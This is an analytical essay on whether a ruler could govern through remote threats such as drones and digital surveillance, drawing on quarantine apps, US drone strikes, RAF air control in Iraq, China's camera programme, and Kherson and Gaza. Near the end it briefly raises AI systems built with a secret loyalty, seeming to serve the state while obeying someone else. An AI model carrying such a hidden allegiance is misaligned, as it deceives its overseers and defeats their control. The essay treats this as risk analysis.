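That is a breach rate of 0.3 percent, counting only breaches that led to a fine, and few prisons could do much better. But quarantine lasted only two weeks, the government paid people for their time, and most of them agreed with the quarantine's purpose. Poland ran a similar scheme through an app that required a selfie within 20 minutes, and it sent police to people who didn't answer.

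A ruler without officers could send an armed drone instead, but it might have killed Hsieh when his phone battery ran out. The drone would need a camera good enough to tell a breach from a dead phone, and the ruler would need a milder response for doubtful cases.

Political opponents are harder to keep at home than quarantined travellers. Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who interrupted a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign, was under house arrest with an electronic bracelet when she fled Russia in October 2022. She cut off the bracelet on the way and reached France with her daughter.

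After the blind activist Chen Guangcheng left prison in 2010, local officials in China used dozens of guards, along with cameras and blocked phone signals, to confine him to his farmhouse in Shandong. In April 2012 he climbed over a wall at night, broke his foot, and reached the American embassy in Beijing with the help of friends. The officials used so many guards because they wanted to silence him as well as keep him at home, and an electronic tag can't stop a visitor from taking a message out.

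### Killing instead of capturing

The United States has had to choose many times between killing a man from the air and capturing him. People still argue about whether Barack Obama's government killed suspected terrorists because it no longer had anywhere to put prisoners.

The timing suggests that drone strikes may have replaced capture under Obama. In January 2009 he ordered the CIA to close its secret prisons and promised to close Guantánamo Bay, and he never sent a new prisoner there. Drone strikes in Pakistan rose from about 36 in 2008 to about 120 in 2010. In the *New York Times* in May 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane wrote that strikes had killed scores of suspects under Obama while only one had come into American custody. Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, told them that the government had an unannounced policy of killing important targets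 instead of capturing them.

In a May 2013 speech, Obama denied that strikes had replaced capture, saying that America preferred to detain, interrogate and prosecute suspects and did not strike when it could capture them. Strikes had also begun to increase in the summer of 2008, under George W. Bush, before any prisons closed. Most of the targets were in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where landing soldiers would have been very dangerous and would have angered the local government.

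Evidence from Afghanistan supports Obama's side of the argument. American troops there kept taking prisoners, and the number they held at Bagram, the main base, rose from about 600 in 2009 to about 3,000 in 2012. A government that had lost interest in detention wouldn't have done that. The pattern fits the less conspiratorial explanation that the Americans captured people where they had soldiers and killed them where they had only drones. Detention policy may still have mattered in close cases, since a commander planning a risky raid would want to know where the prisoner would go.

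In October 2013, American special forces seized Abu Anas al-Libi, an al-Qaeda suspect, outside his home in Tripoli. The same weekend, a team of Navy SEALs landed on the Somali coast to capture a commander of the militant group al-Shabaab, but withdrew without him after meeting heavy fire. Using drones instead would not have risked any of the troops' lives, but a drone could not have brought al-Libi back.

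Killing suspects instead of capturing them also lost information. In April 2011 American forces captured Ahmed Warsame, a Somali who had worked with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, on a boat in the Gulf of Aden. They questioned him on a Navy ship for about two months, and he later pleaded guilty in New York and agreed to cooperate. In 2015 The Intercept published a leaked Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia, which concluded that killing greatly reduced the intelligence available from prisoners and captured material. The study came from a part of the military that wanted more surveillance aircraft, but few people on either side dispute this point.

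A ruler who kills his opponents at home would lose the same information, as well as the chance to discover that he had the wrong person. The lost information might matter less to him than it did to the Americans if he already knew an organiser's friends from cameras and phone records. Such killings can also create new enemies among the survivors.

### Nothing left to lose

Using death as the usual penalty has another disadvantage, which the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria described in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). If two crimes of different seriousness carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from committing the worse one when they would gain more from it. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for what discourages people from choosing the worse crime over the lesser one. He gave the example of a thief who would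 lose his hand for taking five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000".

Suppose the only penalty is death, which does harm *H*, and the ruler catches minor offenders with probability *p*₁ and major offenders with probability *p*₂. Someone who has already decided to commit the minor offence adds only (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*H* to his expected harm by committing the major one instead. If *H* is 100, *p*₁ is 0.3 and *p*₂ is 0.9, the increase is 60. If better cameras then raise *p*₁ to 0.9 as well, the increase falls to zero, and the penalty no longer gives someone breaking curfew a reason not to attack the police station.

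The cameras would also deter some people from breaking curfew. The danger comes from those who break it anyway or by accident.

The Chinese historian Sima Qian wrote that in 209 BC Chen Sheng and Wu Guang were leading about 900 conscripts to a garrison when heavy rain delayed them. The penalty for both lateness and rebellion was death, so they rebelled. The revolt spread, and within three years the Qin dynasty had fallen. The story may be unfair to the dynasty, because Qin legal texts found in 1975 prescribe a scolding or a fine for labourers who arrived late.

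California's 1994 "three strikes" law imposed the same sentence, 25 years to life, for almost any further felony by someone with two serious convictions. The economist Radha Iyengar estimated in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008) that the law reduced crime among these people by 28 percent, but made the crimes they still committed nine percentage points more likely to be violent.

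In 18th-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house was a capital crime. Juries often valued much more expensive goods at 39 shillings to save the thief from execution. They informally varied a penalty that the law made the same for every such theft, which a machine applying the rule exactly would not do.

A ruler can instead write graded punishments into his rules. Suppose he fines people for a minor offence (harm 5), freezes their accounts for a worse one (20), confines them to their homes for a serious one (40) and kills them only for violence (100). If he catches nine in ten offenders of every kind, moving up from the minor offence to violence raises a person's expected punishment by 85.5, compared with no increase when every offence carried death. Iran's sequence of a warning, a few weeks without the car, confiscation and a court case is a real example of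 the lower steps.

Lesser penalties run out once someone has lost her car, her bank account and her right to travel. Prison avoids this problem because it takes away time, which even people who own nothing have, and a sentence can last a week or 20 years. Home confinement can also last any length of time, but it works only if people face a worse penalty for leaving.

The ruler could add penalties between home confinement and killing, such as tear gas, an electric shock or a shot to the leg. These are painful, hard to calibrate and sometimes fatal, and an injured person may need a doctor. He could also make every penalty reversible, as Russia does for men who ignore a draft summons, so that people always have something to regain by complying. This would help with anyone who wants their old life back, but it wouldn't sway a committed opponent.

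The mathematical model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) suggests that better surveillance would leave the ruler facing mainly people whom penalties don't deter. In the model, individuals decide how openly to dissent given the chance of detection, how much the authority tolerates and how severely it punishes. When surveillance is perfect, the bold act exactly as they like and everyone else censors themselves completely, regardless of how much they want to dissent. Real people are less consistent, but a ruler with only graded penalties would have trouble with the bold ones and would need something close to custody for them.

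### What regimes do with better surveillance

If remote tools could replace arrests, governments would arrest fewer people after acquiring them. Xu tested this in China, using a national police surveillance programme called the Golden Shield. Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely discontented has to keep everyone fairly happy with public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, locking them up is cheaper than keeping everyone happy.

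The police ministry tried out street cameras in about 660 counties and city districts, which finished their systems in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared the change in political detentions in these places with the change elsewhere over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, can separate the effect of the cameras from nationwide trends if detentions in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They had moved in parallel before the cameras arrived, and past arrests did not predict which places the ministry chose.

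The data on detentions came from a US congressional commission, which recorded 4,531 usable cases between 2006 and 2017. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13. Xu describes this as almost a doubling. It amounts to about one extra prisoner per county every ten years. One of the estimates that exclude Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing is less than half as large.

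Xu also looked at the programme's earlier phase, which built population databases and systems for tracking identity cards. Counties where it was finished early spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the method, while their welfare spending grew more slowly. The central government paid most of the cost of the surveillance system itself, and these figures exclude that money. Surveillance therefore seems to have made more work for local police.

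By 2017 the gap in political prisoners had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but the data can't show which. If the first explanation is right, surveillance might eventually reduce arrests, but only after officers had made many.

All counts of political prisoners are doubtful. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) points out that regimes delete posts about arrests and convict dissidents of invented non-political crimes. The true number of Chinese political prisoners is surely higher than the commission's count. Comparing each county with itself over time reduces this problem, unless the cameras changed how much the police concealed.

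Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, examined a similar question, whether digital repression replaced violence, in dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, including internet shutdowns, filtering and social media monitoring, into one index of digital repression, and compared its yearly changes with changes in violent repression. Violent repression rose with digital repression instead of falling, even when the researchers left out civil wars and years in which regimes collapsed.

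Digital repression also seemed to prevent protest. In an average year, 58 percent of these dictatorships faced at least one protest, and a rise of one unit on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of a protest by four to six percentage points. So regimes became more violent even as digital tools helped keep people off the streets. Frantz and colleagues argue that regimes use the tools to identify whom to hurt. In Egypt, for example, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

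Their measure of violence, though, covers torture and political killings but not arrests, and the index includes nothing like a frozen account or an ankle tag. The study is therefore better evidence about surveillance and censorship than about punishment in place. Experts rated both kinds of repression, and an expert who hears bad news about a country may rate it worse on both. The researchers also found that regimes with more digital repression were less likely to fall, but a regime that increased its digital repression did not become less likely to fall.

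Anita Gohdes reached a compatible conclusion in her research on Syria and Iran. According to Mary Center's *CPH Tech Policy Brief #8*, she found that surveillance and censorship play a supporting role in violent repression. In Syria, she found that killing became more targeted where the government could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate where it couldn't.

Other researchers expect digital tools to reduce open violence, because a regime that stops protests early has no crowds to shoot at. Political Violence at Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) argues that preventive repression may be part of the reason Egypt has had no protest movement like that of 2011 under President Sisi. But his government has relied heavily on arrests, and human rights groups have estimated that it held around 60,000 political prisoners. It may have needed less shooting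 because it had imprisoned so many people.

Surveillance may depend on arrests to frighten people. Karpa, who ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, argues in *Surveillance Silences the Informed* that surveillance chills political speech because it signals that the state can repress. The signal may wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to the cameras and revise their estimate of the risk. To keep the effect, a government has to punish some people visibly, which most governments do by sending officers.

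All of these regimes had police who would make arrests, so none had to find out how well it could rule without arrests. A ruler whose police refused to arrest people might accept penalties that work on only nine people in ten.

Digital surveillance does seem to replace the people who do the watching. Xu notes that the East German Stasi needed a huge network of human agents, and that such agents can themselves threaten a dictator. Xu expects digital surveillance to reduce dictators' reliance on soldiers, and so the risk of a coup. Even this is uncertain for China, if Pei is right that its informers still matter more than its cameras.

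## Can rule by remote threat last?

A ruler may use a threat to clear people out of an area, to stop them doing something (such as raiding caravans or going out after dark), or to govern them. Clearing an area is the easiest, because people have to obey only once and have their own reasons to flee danger. To stop an act, the ruler has to keep watching for as long as the ban lasts. To govern, he needs people to work, pay taxes and inform on their neighbours, and a machine that could kill a man for not going to work can't easily detect whether he is working well.

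Most governments that have relied on threats from the air wanted only to keep people quiet or make them leave. Their record is therefore weaker evidence about governing than it may seem.

### Policing Iraq from the air

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War, and in 1920 much of the country rebelled. *Air Control*, Corum's sceptical history of what followed, puts the cost of suppressing the revolt at £40 million. Britain lost 1,040 soldiers killed or missing, and perhaps 8,450 rebels died. The Royal Air Force (RAF), a new service that the army and navy wanted to take over, offered to police Iraq for far less. In October 1922 it took command of all British forces there.

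Its method, known as air control, replaced expeditions in which soldiers marched to a rebellious village, burned it and marched home. One RAF officer wrote in 1921 that aircraft should attack "houses, inhabitants, crops and cattle" day and night, so that the threat alone would later be enough. After complaints in Parliament, the RAF emphasized warnings more. Officers were supposed to tell a tribe the government's terms and give people time to leave their villages. If the tribe didn't give in, aircraft would bomb the houses to disrupt daily life until it did.

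The policy's designers also expected people to overestimate how closely the RAF was watching them. Satia (2014), in *Drones*, quotes the theory that everyone in a village would think the man in the aeroplane "is actually looking at him".

Remote threats sometimes worked well. In 1933 Yemeni tribesmen raided a tribe under British protection in Aden, drove off its livestock and took hostages for ransom. The small British garrison threatened to bomb the raiders, who promptly returned what they had taken. In Iraq the RAF bombed several tribes for not paying taxes, and Corum says that payment then reached a satisfactory level. Remote threats suit tax collection because a tribe can pay all at once and an official can count the money.

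But pilots couldn't tell whom to bomb or when to stop, so the RAF relied on Special Service officers, who got to know the tribes, picked out the villages and judged when the bombing had worked. According to one account that Satia quotes, tribesmen felt bound by custom to welcome such an officer as a guest, even though he told them he was mapping their villages for bombing.

Pilots often couldn't find the right target even with this help. They got lost, failed to spot whole groups of Bedouin on the move and sometimes bombed the wrong town. On India's North-West Frontier, where the RAF used the same method, 102 of the 182 bombs it dropped in November 1928 missed the target villages.

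Serious rebellions also required soldiers. The RAF bombed Sulaymaniyah, the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for months, but he fought on. His men camouflaged their camps and moved at night, and other Kurds sent smoke signals when aircraft approached. The British needed three years, and columns of soldiers and police, to drive him into Iran. The RAF had four companies of armoured cars, at least one Indian army brigade stayed until the 1930s, and by 1926 the new Iraqi army had six infantry battalions and four cavalry regiments. In Syria, the French commander wanted more squadrons so that he could send soldiers home, but when 40,000 tribesmen rebelled in 1925, France sent in 30,000 troops.

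The British did not always keep the promise that people who obeyed would be safe. Officers often bombed without warning because they thought surprise had more effect. On the Frontier, the RAF warned troublesome tribes that it would bomb any assembly, normally defined as ten people. One flight commander later recalled finding nine, deciding that this was "within ten per cent", and blowing them up.

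When Arabs in Palestine revolted in 1936, the local RAF commander, Arthur Harris, wanted to bomb "each village that speaks out of turn". The army refused. Palestine was more urban than Iraq and had better communications with the outside world, and Corum thinks the refusal saved air control from a very public failure. The British mostly used air control in remote places, where they wanted little from people except taxes and quiet.

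Historians disagree about whether British air control in Iraq succeeded. The best-known study is David Omissi's. According to MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of his book, British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million to under £3.5 million in 1925, and Omissi concluded that air control had preserved British influence without the cost of an army garrison. Some of the saving came from shifting costs to India, whose budget covered the Indian troops, and to Iraq, whose revenue paid for the local levies, soldiers whom British officers recruited and trained.

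Satia calls air control's success a myth. In her account it killed large numbers of people, gave Iraqis good reason to fear Western control, and ended with the revolution of 1958, which overthrew the government that had tolerated the British. Corum's judgement falls between theirs. He thinks bombing kept many people in line for a while, but that a tribe typically offended again within a year or two, and that aircraft alone never put down a serious rebellion.

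They are partly answering different questions. Britain wanted a friendly government in Iraq at low cost, and it had one for most of the 36 years from 1922 to 1958, a result many rulers would accept. But that government also had tax collectors, police and an army, and the army overthrew it. In July 1958 a brigade ordered to Jordan marched into Baghdad instead, and soldiers killed the king. This offers little reassurance to a ruler who relies on aircraft because he fears his own soldiers, since the aircraft in Iraq had never been enough without soldiers.

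### Drones over Pakistan

In *RAF Air Policing over Iraq*, Gray warns against drawing shallow conclusions from this history. Many of the RAF's biplanes had no bombsights, whereas a modern drone can watch a house for days and hit a single room.

The United States began using drones against militants in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2004. About three million people lived there, the Pakistani state was barely present, and the Americans had no open military presence. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, studied the area's seven districts, called agencies, week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They compared weeks with and without strikes in the same agency, after allowing for anything that affected all seven agencies that week.

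Any such comparison is difficult because the Americans struck more often where violence was already rising. Johnston and Sarbahi respond that the exact week of a strike depended largely on chance factors such as cloud cover, whether an armed drone was free, and the schedules of the officials who had to approve it.

They found that agencies suffered 0.88 militant attacks a week on average, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Their estimates imply that one extra strike would cut the number of people militants killed or injured from 2.77 a week to 1.73, though they say this probably overstates what drones could achieve. Attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often suspect of informing, fell slightly. Violence did not move to neighbouring areas.

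Johnston and Sarbahi don't claim that any of these effects lasted beyond the week of the strike. If militants only postponed their attacks, the following weeks would have more attacks, which would make the weeks with strikes look better by comparison.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, looked at a longer period and found a larger effect. They estimated that the drone programme reduced violence in the area it covered by nine to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month. In the year before, the area had suffered about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month. The strikes did too little damage to explain the fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to militants' fear of being targeted, which led them to move around less, avoid communicating and stop trusting each other. This effect is close to what the RAF had hoped for, and the study is probably the best evidence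 that a remote threat can suppress an activity for longer than a few days.

Mahmood and Jetter (2019) found the opposite. They studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 and concluded that strikes encouraged terrorism. To separate cause from effect, they used the wind, which affects whether drones can fly but presumably has little other influence on militants, so any link between wind and later attacks should come from the strikes. The political scientist Aqil Shah, whose work Butt (2019) reviews, interviewed people in Pakistan and found no significant effect on the recruitment of militants. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because a strike could keep militants indoors for a week and still give them more reasons to fight later.

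None of this research tests whether a government can rule by drone, because the Americans wanted almost nothing except information from the people living under the drones. Militants still controlled much of North Waziristan after ten years of strikes. In June 2014 Pakistan's army went in to drive them out, and close to a million people fled.

### Informers

A threat makes people obey only if obeying makes them safer, so whoever carries it out has to know who disobeyed. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a theory of civil war on this point in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). An army usually doesn't know which villagers are helping its enemy, but their neighbours do. The neighbours will tell the army only if they expect it to protect them from revenge, so the army gets the best information where it already has most of the control. Where the enemy is in charge, hardly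 anyone dares to talk. An army that attacks there anyway will hit people more or less at random, and because being innocent doesn't keep them safe, they may as well join the side that offers some protection.

On this theory, a ruler with no one on the ground should know the least and harm his own cause the most. American bombing in Vietnam fits this prediction. In a 2011 study, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas tracked who controlled individual hamlets at several points in 1969. The Americans tended to bomb hamlets where the communist Viet Cong were already strong, so the researchers used several methods to compare bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed. They found that bombing consistently shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

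The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin later found a cleaner test. An American computer program turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score, then rounded it to a security grade. Hamlets with worse grades got more bombs. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose scores were nearly identical but rounded to different grades. Those bombed more heavily had more Viet Cong activity afterwards and weaker local government.

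Some evidence from Chechnya is contrary. Jason Lyall found in 2009 that when Russian troops shelled villages more or less at random, rebel attacks from those villages fell by about a quarter compared with similar unshelled villages. But Russia also had soldiers and Chechen allies on the ground, so people there were not ruled by remote threat alone.

Machines might be able to supply what informers know. Johnston and Sarbahi think drones already weaken Kalyvas's argument, because they can collect information where the Americans have no troops and then kill selectively. Kalyvas also found that neighbours sometimes denounce people to settle private quarrels. Phones and cameras don't have this problem. But Johnston and Sarbahi note that strikes on specific individuals reportedly relied on networks of informants.

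People who watch someone closely from a distance can still misunderstand what he is doing. On 29 August 2021 American drones followed Zemari Ahmadi around Kabul for about eight hours. A neighbour could have told the analysts that he was an aid worker, but they mistook the water containers he was loading into his car for explosives, and the strike killed him and nine others, including seven children.

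In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 men in Gaza as suspected militants. The intelligence officers it interviewed said the software misidentified one man in ten, and that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, software can name suspects much faster than informers can. But Lavender learned from the files of known militants, whom people first had to identify.

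*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that these systems are good at confirming the identity of someone a government already suspects, but much worse at picking out dangerous people among millions of citizens who have given no grounds for suspicion. So a ruler may learn from cameras where a known organiser is sleeping, but he will probably still need informers to learn who is about to replace her.

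### Kherson and Gaza

Russian drones have made parts of southern Ukraine almost impossible to live in without Russian soldiers on the ground. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 but kept troops across the Dnipro river. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that since July 2024 Russian drone pilots there had deliberately attacked civilians, following pedestrians, cars and buses, and striking ambulances that came to help. By October 2025 the commission had counted more than 200 civilians killed and about 2,000 injured by short-range drones along some 300 kilometres of the river. Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram shared videos of the attacks and told people to leave.

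The commission concluded that Russia had committed murder and forcible transfer as crimes against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians. Thousands of people have fled, and many of those who remain are old, ill or poor. Kherson's population has fallen from about 280,000 before the war to well under 100,000. Drones account for only part of this decline, since many people left during the Russian occupation or because of shelling.

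Russia still doesn't control Kherson. Ukrainian officials run the city, residents pay Ukrainian taxes, and workers hang nets over the roads to catch drones. Russian drone pilots can punish people for going outside, but they can't make them do anything for Russia.

Israel has given people in Gaza much more specific orders. On 13 October 2023 it told 1.1 million people in the north to move south within 24 hours. Most left over the following weeks, but several hundred thousand stayed because they were ill, had nowhere to go or feared they could never return. Later, residents described quadcopters with loudspeakers flying over streets and shelters and ordering everyone out. In Jabalia in late 2024, many of the people who obeyed had to walk through checkpoints where soldiers detained some of the men. The drones sent people to where soldiers could arrest them, much as Ukrainian drones lead prisoners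 to Ukrainian infantry.

In July 2025, +972 published interviews with Israeli soldiers who said they had dropped grenades from commercial drones on Palestinians, including unarmed people, to clear areas and stop anyone from returning. According to the soldiers, residents often did not know where the boundary was until someone died crossing it. The Israeli army says it does not target civilians.

The orders still didn't determine where people would live. The UN estimated that about nine in ten people in Gaza had fled their homes at least once, many repeatedly. Leaving did not make them safe, because Israel also bombed areas it had sent people to, including al-Mawasi on the coast. When a ceasefire began in January 2025, hundreds of thousands walked back to the north within days, though much of it was rubble.

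People in Kherson and Gaza were mostly fleeing, and the threat stopped controlling them once the attacks ended or they were out of range. In Gaza, many people also went where Israel told them to, which is slightly more than flight. But Israel had a large army inside the territory, Hamas kept some control of daily life, and aid agencies did much of the work of feeding people. Neither Russia nor Israel was trying to get these people to work, pay or inform as subjects.

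### Mistakes

A ruler who wanted to govern by remote threat would first have to avoid punishing too many innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that identifies threats with 99 percent accuracy in a population where one person in 10,000 is a threat. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats and 9,999 innocent people. If the ruler killed everyone it flagged, about 99 percent of the dead would be innocent.

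If the ruler ran the system once a week and the errors fell on different people each time, an obedient person would have a 41 percent chance of being wrongly flagged within a year. Suppose someone thinks she has an even chance of escaping punishment if she disobeys. Under the compliance rule, if the ruler wrongly punishes 10 in 100 obedient people, she would obey an order that harms her by up to 44, on a scale where the punishment is 100. If he wrongly punishes 41 in 100, she would obey only if the harm were 15 or less.

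The ruler could run a second, independent test on everyone the first one flagged, which would leave about 100 innocent people and 98 real threats still flagged. He could also start with a warning or a fine. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore too confident when they call a perfect police state mathematically impossible on these grounds, at least if "perfect" means good enough for a dictator. But independent tests are hard to find. The analysts in Kabul, for example, shared the same video and made the same mistake.

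Some regimes have also survived making enormous numbers of mistakes. Stalin's secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them to fill quotas, and most were innocent of the charges against them. Most people still went on obeying, perhaps because anyone who refused was almost certain to be punished. But Stalin called off the mass operations after about 16 months, and he needed a very large secret police force to carry them out.

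### Mass refusal

No ruler can punish everyone. If he can punish 1,000 people a day and a million refuse an order, each runs a risk of one in 1,000 a day. Iran's hijab rules weakened in roughly this way, because so many women broke them that each warning meant less.

A ruler who can punish only 1,000 people can in theory compel a million. He gives everyone a number and announces that each day he will punish the 1,000 refusers with the lowest numbers. The first 1,000 people are certain to be punished if they refuse, so they obey. Person 1,001 can work out that they will all obey and that she would therefore be punished if she refused, so she obeys too. The same reasoning applies to everyone after her, up to the last person in the city.

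The threat fails if at least 1,000 people would rather be punished than obey, because everyone behind them on the list can refuse safely. If 50 in every 1,000 people defied the ruler, as in the earlier example, he would face 50,000 refusers in a city of a million. He could kill them over 50 days, at 1,000 a day, but their families and friends might join the refusers in the meantime.

Governments have defeated mass refusal by killing protesters. In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that surveillance cameras didn't keep them off the streets, and that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. The shooters could have refused, so a ruler with enough armed drones might find it easier to order a massacre than Iran's leaders did.

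### Losing the work

Most rulers depend on what their subjects produce, and threats alone are a poor way of getting it. But people under a hated government mostly keep working, because they need to eat. In 1942 Germany took more than a third of France's national income with a fairly small occupation force. The French government and police stayed in place, though, employers still paid wages, and German troops could go wherever they needed to. When the Germans demanded more and began conscripting French workers for factories in Germany, many young men hid, and some joined the resistance.

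The strongest argument that rule by remote threat could last is that a regime relying on oil or automated industry would only have to keep people away from its wells and machines.

But it would weaken the ruler's assurance that people who obey will be spared. A ruler who needs miners has a reason not to kill the ones who obey, which makes his promise easier to believe. If he has no use for them, they have to rely on his goodwill. They might obey anyway because they see no alternative, or they might decide to fight while they still can. He would also have less reason to feed them or give them medical care, so the regime might do little more than confine them.

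### Attacks on the machines

People who can't fight the drones directly can attack what the drones depend on, such as power lines, radio masts and factories. They can also use drones themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, had unsuspecting drivers take them across Russia, and launched them at air bases, one of them in Siberia. The drones damaged or destroyed a number of Russia's long-range bombers. Russia's domestic security service, one of the largest in the world, didn't find the trucks in time.

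Myanmar's army has faced this problem at home. After it seized power in 2021, it bombed villages it could not hold, while rebels adapted cheap commercial drones to drop explosives on its bases. In late 2023 an alliance of armed groups overran a large part of the north, although it had no air force. The army then bought jammers and large numbers of drones, and in 2025 it won back several towns. A government can usually outspend rebels once it takes a weapon seriously. But the army still used infantry to retake those towns, and it had started conscripting young people in 2024 to find enough soldiers.

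Rebels in Myanmar can train and build drones in the hills or across the border. A ruler whose opponents had no safe territory would be in a stronger position than Myanmar's army, but he would still have to guard a great many power lines, and cutting one takes very little skill.

### The people who run the machines

Ruling by machine doesn't remove the need for loyal people. Satia reports that nearly 200 people supported a single patrol by a Predator or Reaper, the large American drones, including crews who launched and landed the aircraft and analysts who studied the video. The Afghan air force lost this kind of support in the summer of 2021, when the American contractors who maintained most of its aircraft left. Many of the aircraft were soon unable to fly, and Kabul fell in August. The air force's collapse was only one of several causes, but the government had lost one of its main advantages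 over the Taliban without a battle.

Small drones need far fewer people, and software can already do some of the flying and watching. A ruler might therefore need only a few thousand technicians. He could pay them well and house them away from everyone else, and, as Berkowitz argued, they would find their work easier to justify than soldiers do. A ruler who bought the machines abroad would also depend on the supplier for parts and updates, so a large country that makes its own would be safer than a small one.

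But the fewer people a ruler depends on, the more harm each of them can do him. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the state but obey someone else. The ruler would have as much to fear from this as his subjects would, because someone who controlled the software wouldn't need to persuade any soldiers to join a coup.

The ruler could divide control among several rivals so that the machines fire only if all of them agree, much as some countries require two officers to launch a nuclear missile. But the ruler would then depend on people again, because any one of the rivals could stop the machines by refusing.
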